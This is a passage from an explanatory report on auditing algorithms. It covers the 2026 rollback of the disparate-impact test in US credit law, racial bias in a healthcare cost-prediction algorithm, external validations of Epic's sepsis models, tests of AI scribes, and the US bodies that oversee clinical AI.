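Finland dealt with a similar problem more openly. In 2018, its National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi in a case brought by the government's anti-discrimination ombudsman. The company had refused a man credit based on statistics about people of his sex, age, native language and area, without assessing his own finances. The tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It banned the practice, set a €100,000 fine if the company continued, and published its reasoning.

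### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

The CFPB's amendment to Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026, took effect on July 21 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The amendment removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims. Intentional discrimination, including through a proxy, remains illegal.

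The CFPB mainly argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The CFPB also argues that the Supreme Court has never accepted disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, and says the amendment carries out presidential orders.

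When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about consequences that does not appear in the credit law. That difference helps the CFPB's case. But the government had long held, in its commentary on Regulation B, that Congress intended the effects test to apply to credit. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency reversed a position of nearly 50 years despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so they may reject the CFPB's.

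The amendment also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. This could weaken redlining cases. It also matters for audits, because a test of approval rates can't detect people the lender's marketing never reached.

By the end of October 2026, opponents had filed two lawsuits. The first, in the federal court for the District of Columbia, seeks to overturn the amendment, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which had also negotiated with Upstart.

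### Why lenders still test

Mortgage lenders have the clearest reason to keep testing for disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on it. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon these tests and notes that many states also allow such claims. Massachusetts accused Earnest of breaking state consumer-protection law as well as the federal credit law, so part of a similar case could survive the amendment. A lender that uses one model nationwide has to meet the strictest state's rules.

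A later administration could also restore the effects test, and borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so the risk from loans refused today may be small. But that protection doesn't cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act, or a model the lender keeps using after the rule changes.

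Lenders also have a commercial reason to test. If a model overestimates one group's risk, the lender turns away customers who would have repaid. Upstart tests for this separately from disparate impact. This test can improve profits, but it won't necessarily lead a lender to adopt a model like Model 2, which was expected to reduce profits.

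## Healthcare: testing a clinical algorithm on local patients

A hospital can follow patients with low scores as well as high ones and check whether its model was right about both, whereas a lender learns nothing more about the borrowers it refused. External validation means testing a model on people and places other than those its developers used. But hospitals commonly install sepsis-prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

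Suppose a hospital is considering software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its auditors could work in this order:

1. Define the decision that the alert should change. If staff have already given antibiotics, a warning comes too late to help.
2. Check what the developers trained the model to predict, which may not be the illness itself.
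3. Run the model silently, so that it scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the scores.
4. Compare its performance between groups of patients.
5. Turn on the alerts and observe what clinicians do with them.
6. Keep measuring, because patients, treatments and software change.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known failure at the second step involved software that selects patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

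The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. They contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and included the algorithm's inputs, its scores and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

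Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses that no doctor has found, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

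When the researchers compared costs instead, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. By predicting cost accurately, the algorithm therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients.

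The algorithm passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have missed this and concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff. These figures give white patients an impact ratio of about 0.63.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the selected patients rose to 46.5%. This figure relies on hindsight about who was ill, so no real model would be likely to reach it. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

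| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The patients selected by predicted illness accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the hospital has to decide whether the programme is for the sickest patients or the most expensive ones. Predicting cost was defensible, since such programmes aim partly to save money, and it was the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so the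 standard test could not have revealed the fault.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That was an experiment, and the study does not show whether hospitals later selected patients more fairly.

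A small hospital may not have enough patients to train several models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method its developers used to identify the least biased of the same three targets from data on 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and examines how the choice of inputs also matters.

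### Counting true and false alerts

A sepsis alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. In this invented example, a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals. Sepsis affects 7% of patients at the first and 2% at the second.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
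|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts (60% of them) | 42 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 28 | 8 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 93 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 42 of 135 (31%) | 12 of 110 (11%) |

Staff at the first hospital would respond to about two false alerts for each true one, and staff at the second to about eight. The difference arises because the second hospital has fewer cases to find, not because the model is worse there. The 31% from the first hospital is accurate, but a vendor that advertises it would mislead the second.

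Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, so a buyer can't just insert its own sepsis rate into the vendor's figures.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic's medical records software serves 54% of patients in the United States. In 2018, the company released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the main figures:

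- The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays.
- The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.
- At a score of 6 or more, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.
- It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they reassessed a patient at every alert and looked only for sepsis that began within four hours, they would need to assess 109 to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

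Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined. He says Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the clinician intervened. Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong, but says its definition is not the one that matters to patients.

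Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would reduce false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then miss more. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Later results suggest that Epic's argument about tuning was stronger.

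Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but the model raised alerts in about 6,900 hospital stays, or roughly 38 stays for each of those patients.

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model's first version, with a total sample of 922,754, and found an average AUC of 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a nine-hospital study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

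A later study suggested that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a test of the model on 77,000 adults. When researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

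### What the second version improved

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong was also the first author of the largest outside test of it, which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the old one at all four. For each system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

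| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth's alerts were right more often than Michigan's, even though MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, which should have made its alerts less reliable. The model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, perhaps because Michigan's patients had more complicated illnesses. The thresholds also varied between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

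The 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it caught only 42% of the total.

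The definition of sepsis also affects the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's hospitals in New England. They counted 2,366 cases under one definition and 5,832 under another, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An auditor should therefore choose the definition before seeing the results.

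### Why hospitals run a model silently first

Treatment can make a model look worse or better than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as false. An alert can also count as correct when the patient doesn't have sepsis, because a common research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and the alert may prompt those orders.

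In a silent trial, staff don't see the model's alerts, so the alerts can't influence treatment. Mass General Brigham ran one from March to August 2024, with the model calculating scores every 15 minutes. The hospitals had trained it on about 250,000 of their own earlier visits. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alerts, it caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits. About 11% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and the typical warning came 3.4 hours beforehand.

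Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model's predictions depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new version depends less on doctors' suspicions, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

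A silent trial can still overstate a model's accuracy if the auditor evaluates one score per patient instead of every score the model produces. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently during 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used the standard method, which takes one score per stay. For a patient with sepsis, that is the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. But a nurse on duty doesn't know when those eight hours start. When the researchers instead judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

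These hospitals used Epic's general version without local training. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.84 for Mass General Brigham's locally trained version, judging individual predictions over eight hours. The two studies calculated AUC differently, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the value of local training, but it is a good reason to try it.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI in use, found that silent testing varies and that hospitals have no agreed standard for it.

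### Comparing groups of patients

In the Boston study, the model caught 63% of sepsis cases in white patients, 60% in Black patients and 59% in Asian patients. In each group, 13% to 16% of flagged patients had sepsis. By these measures the model performed similarly across racial groups, but staff would still face 24 false alerts for each true one. An audit that checked only for gaps between groups would have passed the model, even though it might be of little use to anyone.

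The model's performance varied much more by age. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of sepsis cases, though this figure is based on just 54 cases. Among those over 69, it caught 67% but also flagged about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. A hospital could consider separate thresholds for different age groups, which would be much harder for an employer or lender to justify.

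Equal figures across groups can also hide unequal care. The research definition counts only patients whom doctors tested and treated for infection. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients count as healthy, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out untreated cases. To look for such cases, auditors could ask doctors to review the full records of a sample of patients from each group, including some whom the model did not flag.

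### What clinicians do with the alerts

A silent trial can't show whether staff will act on an alert, or whether acting on it helps the patient. Once the alerts are on, the hospital can record how often staff dismiss them, what they do next and how long it takes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists these overrides and later actions as the main evidence about tools whose output a person reviews.

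Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias, although hospitals often assume that clinicians will correct a model's mistakes. The researchers could check this because doctors made many of the decisions about who joined the care programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random from patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

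Too many alerts make careful review harder. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first one, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. In the Boston study, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later warnings that mattered.

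Epic says its software has helped clinicians save thousands of lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, which found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. But staff paying more attention to sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. A trial that randomly assigned some wards to receive alerts would be more convincing, though it would cost more than comparing old and new records.

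### Monitoring for decline

Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline, but their trial lasted less than six months. Monitoring gets harder once the alerts are on, because they change treatment and therefore outcomes. Wong and colleagues checked that sepsis rates had stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests that the new alerts had not greatly changed how often doctors recorded sepsis. A hospital can also track things that treatment affects less, such as missing test results and changes in the software version.

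A hospital may keep using a model even after someone finds a fault in it. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor models or decide to retire them.

### Checking notes written by AI

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. An auditor checks a scribe by comparing the note with what the doctor and patient said, because a scribe produces no risk score to test.

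SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of the more ambitious tests of AI scribes, which Sebastian Fox and colleagues published in August. They ran 142 consultations, 57 of them mock, through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe recorded that the doctor had applied the splint. Because all three scribes processed the same consultations, the researchers could compare them directly. They did not observe whether a busy doctor would have caught the mistake before signing the note.

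Scribes also leave things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. All six omitted something at least once, yet the evaluators rated every product's notes "good" or "excellent". A general rating can therefore hide omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice because a doctor checking a fluent note has to remember what is missing.

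*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared clinician-written and AI-written notes for 18 appointments at an outpatient clinic. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. They scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and the study was far too small to measure rare but dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose.

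Larger studies have relied on doctors to check the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They reviewed 356 of these for additions, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. No one compared these ratings with what happened to patients. The researchers also used the vendor's figures on how much of each note doctors edited, which are hard to interpret because a doctor may leave a note unchanged without reading it closely.

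*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit a random sample of their own notes. The scribe occasionally invented or omitted details, so they considered it safe only if someone checked every note. The researchers say independent validation is difficult because vendors keep their models secret, but an auditor can compare a recording with a note without access to the model. The greater obstacles are getting patients' consent to keep the recordings and paying clinicians to listen to them.

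Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses in real records. With 27 such products in use, tests of three or six provide little evidence about the others.

Some language models also suggest diagnoses, so an auditor has to test the doctor and the model together. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with or without an AI assistant questioned simulated patients voiced by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the cases and measured how often doctors reached the right diagnosis and how often they adopted a wrong one that the AI had suggested. A test of the model alone would miss how often doctors adopt its errors. However, the cases were deliberately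 difficult, and doctors without the assistant had no other diagnostic aids, so the comparison may overstate how much the assistant would help in normal practice. The study also couldn't measure whether anyone's health improved, because it had no real patients.

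## Healthcare: who checks the hospital and the vendor

No federal rule requires American hospitals to test a prediction model on their own patients before using it. Several bodies can examine the model, the vendor or the hospital, but a tool can reach patients without any of them checking its error rates.

Suppose a company that sells medical records software adds a tool that estimates each patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. Nurses phone the patients with high scores after they go home. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the tool only if it is legally a medical device. Until December 28, 2026, the federal office that certifies records software requires the vendor to disclose how it built and tested the tool. Civil-rights officials can investigate if they learn of a problem. A private accreditor will review how the hospital manages its AI if the hospital applies.

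### Which software the FDA treats as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the conditions. The software must meet all four:

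1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, for example by recommending options.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

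Software that looks for tumours in scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that suggests a drug dose and shows the guideline and blood test it used can meet all four. It is harder for a sepsis alarm to meet the fourth, because a doctor with minutes to act can't study how a model weighed dozens of inputs.

The vendor first decides whether its product is a medical device, and it doesn't have to ask the FDA. The FDA's 2022 guidance included software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Yet hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance, while another company submitted its sepsis software, Sepsis ImmunoScore, for FDA review and got authorisation in 2024.

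The readmission tool may avoid FDA review more easily. The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software, including software for managing the health of patient populations and for analysing past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted patients' costs from their claims, closely fits that description. So the best-documented case of racial bias in American healthcare software involved a kind of tool that the FDA would probably not review today.

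The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful software. The main change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

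Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Cooley calls the updates incremental, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the changes more than minor and says it was unusual for the FDA to make them without asking for public comment. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A day later, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

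### What clearance requires

Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. For software that reads scans, this usually means testing its accuracy on stored images. The FDA rarely asks for a trial showing that patients do better. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo process instead, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which normally involves clinical trials.

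The FDA clears a product for a stated use based on evidence the company submits. It doesn't assess how the product will perform at a particular hospital. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so even a cleared model of this kind would need local testing.

### The disclosures that end on December 28

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so vendors have little practical choice but to get certified. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had a certified system.

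ONC used this influence in a rule known as HTI-1. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that included a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. For the readmission tool, a hospital could look up:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- which patients it was meant for, and its known risks and limits
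- what data the developers trained it on
- how they validated it and how well it performed
- how they planned to maintain and monitor it

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of these tools. It set no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups, but it gave a hospital's own reviewers something to check the tool against.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, drops only 14 but still removes these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026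 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

ONC mainly argues that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. It also says that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law. The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, not bedside clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The commenters' argument is stronger, since a purchasing committee needs to read the disclosures only once, before it buys. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also weak, because many of the predictive tools in records software fall outside FDA review.

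Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A chain of 40 hospitals can probably insist on it, but a single rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

### What a federal check found in Medicare

The government checks some AI vendors when it is the customer. In a pilot called WISeR, Medicare uses six AI vendors in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records on the pilot and released a second set in October 2026. According to them, within three months Medicare officials had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The officials had not announced any of this.

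In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). The software may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But the outcome depends heavily on these clinicians, which matters particularly because the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on refused care.

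### The duty to look for discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. In 2024, the health department applied it to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers simple formulas and flowcharts as well as AI, and applies to both insurers and hospitals.

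Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use protected traits, such as race, as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. A hospital might find an old formula that adjusts kidney test results for Black patients and replace it with one that ignores race.

The main weakness of the search is that it starts from a tool's inputs, so it would have missed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital has no specific duty to compare the tool's results between groups.

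The health department said in 2024 that, in judging whether a hospital had acted reasonably, it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it had a process for evaluating tools, and what the vendor had told it about possible bias. ONC relies on anti-discrimination law to deal with biased algorithms, but through HTI-5 it is removing a source of the vendor information that hospitals need to comply with that law.

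Enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that changed priorities, a departmental reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. The duty was still in the federal regulations in July 2026 (eCFR, 2026), but the administration has told agencies to give low priority to unintentional discrimination, the kind a clinical algorithm is most likely to cause. Patients are also unlikely to complain about a score they don't know exists.

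### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission is a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, and accreditation can help a hospital qualify for Medicare payments. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit founded by clinicians, and its members include large hospital systems and technology companies. The two announced a partnership in June 2025. The Joint Commission (2025) said it would bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations.

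The Joint Commission and CHAI published their first guidance that September. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* lists local validation and monitoring among the guidance's recommendations. The guidance also calls for hospitals to assess risk and bias and to report safety problems, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. It isn't binding, but a hospital that followed it would test the readmission tool on its own patients and keep checking it afterwards.

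In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification, also voluntary, based on the guidance (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). A month later, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn it. Like certification under ISO/IEC 42001, this is a governance audit. The Joint Commission reviews how the organisation handles safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The certification does not evaluate or certify individual AI products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes.

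CHAI had a more ambitious plan for testing the products themselves. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in a medical journal in December 2023, proposed that shared laboratories test models on data from many hospitals and report the results. Nigam Shah wrote it with colleagues who included FDA and ONC officials. No federal rule requires a vendor to use such a laboratory.

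Critics worried about who would run the testing laboratories. Some large hospital systems develop and sell AI, and Republican members of Congress objected that these hospital systems and big technology companies could end up judging smaller rivals. CHAI replied that laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure alone is a modest safeguard, as it is with auditors' fees. Banning laboratories from testing products in which they or their owners have a stake would address the objection more directly.

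Cost is the other objection. A hospital needs analysts to validate models and staff to keep the records that a certifier wants to see, and many small hospitals have neither. Supporters answer that shared testing would help these hospitals most, because they could read a laboratory's report instead of repeating its work. The Joint Commission has also opened its certification to small rural hospitals and to organisations it doesn't accredit, but being eligible doesn't help them pay for analysts.

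In England, a hospital can't simply rely on the vendor's work, as an American hospital may. Two long-standing NHS safety standards require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that uses it to assess what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Each must have a named clinician who takes responsibility for its assessment. These are still self-assessments, and they concern patient safety more than gaps between patient groups.

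### How many hospitals test their models

The best-known figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% reported using their own data to test models for accuracy, and 44% reported using it to test for bias.

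ONC's brief on the 2024 survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, gives higher figures, roughly four-fifths for accuracy and three-quarters for bias. Some of the increase is probably real, since hospitals had another year to set up their procedures, but the figures also depend on how researchers count. The survey asks hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they have evaluated. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as testing its models only if it evaluated most or all of them. Including hospitals that evaluated just a few would produce a higher figure from the same answers.

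The answers are also self-reported. One person fills in the survey for each hospital, and nobody checks what "evaluated for bias" meant at that hospital. It could mean a careful comparison of missed cases or a quick look at the vendor's slides with some local numbers added. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* describes limited evaluation on local data as a notable gap in hospitals' practice.

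The next surveys may also have to ask about generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* bases the finding in its title on answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. A hospital that truthfully reports testing all its predictive models may not have tested its AI scribes, which its doctors may use far more.

### Richer and poorer hospitals

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed models of their own. Hospitals that build models already employ people who can test them. In the 2024 survey, predictive AI was also more than twice as common at hospitals in a larger system as at independent ones. Patients at poorer hospitals are therefore less likely to encounter a predictive model, but if they do, the hospital is less likely to have tested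 it locally.

These hospitals depend more on what the vendor tells them. In 2023, 79% of the hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their records software, the kind of vendor HTI-1 covered. A teaching hospital can run its own tests when the disclosures end, but a small hospital may have only the vendor's sales material.

Even with more money, a small hospital might have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy reliably. A hospital with 1,500 patient stays a year and sepsis in 2% of them would have 30 cases. If its model caught 18, the measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. If six of the 30 patients were Black, the hospital could learn almost nothing from a comparison by race. It would need to pool its results with those of similar hospitals or collect several years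 of data, by which time the vendor might have replaced the model.

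## Reporting the findings and getting faults corrected

An audit may find a fault and still change nothing. The report may be too vague to act on, or it may never reach anyone with a reason to act.

### What a usable report contains

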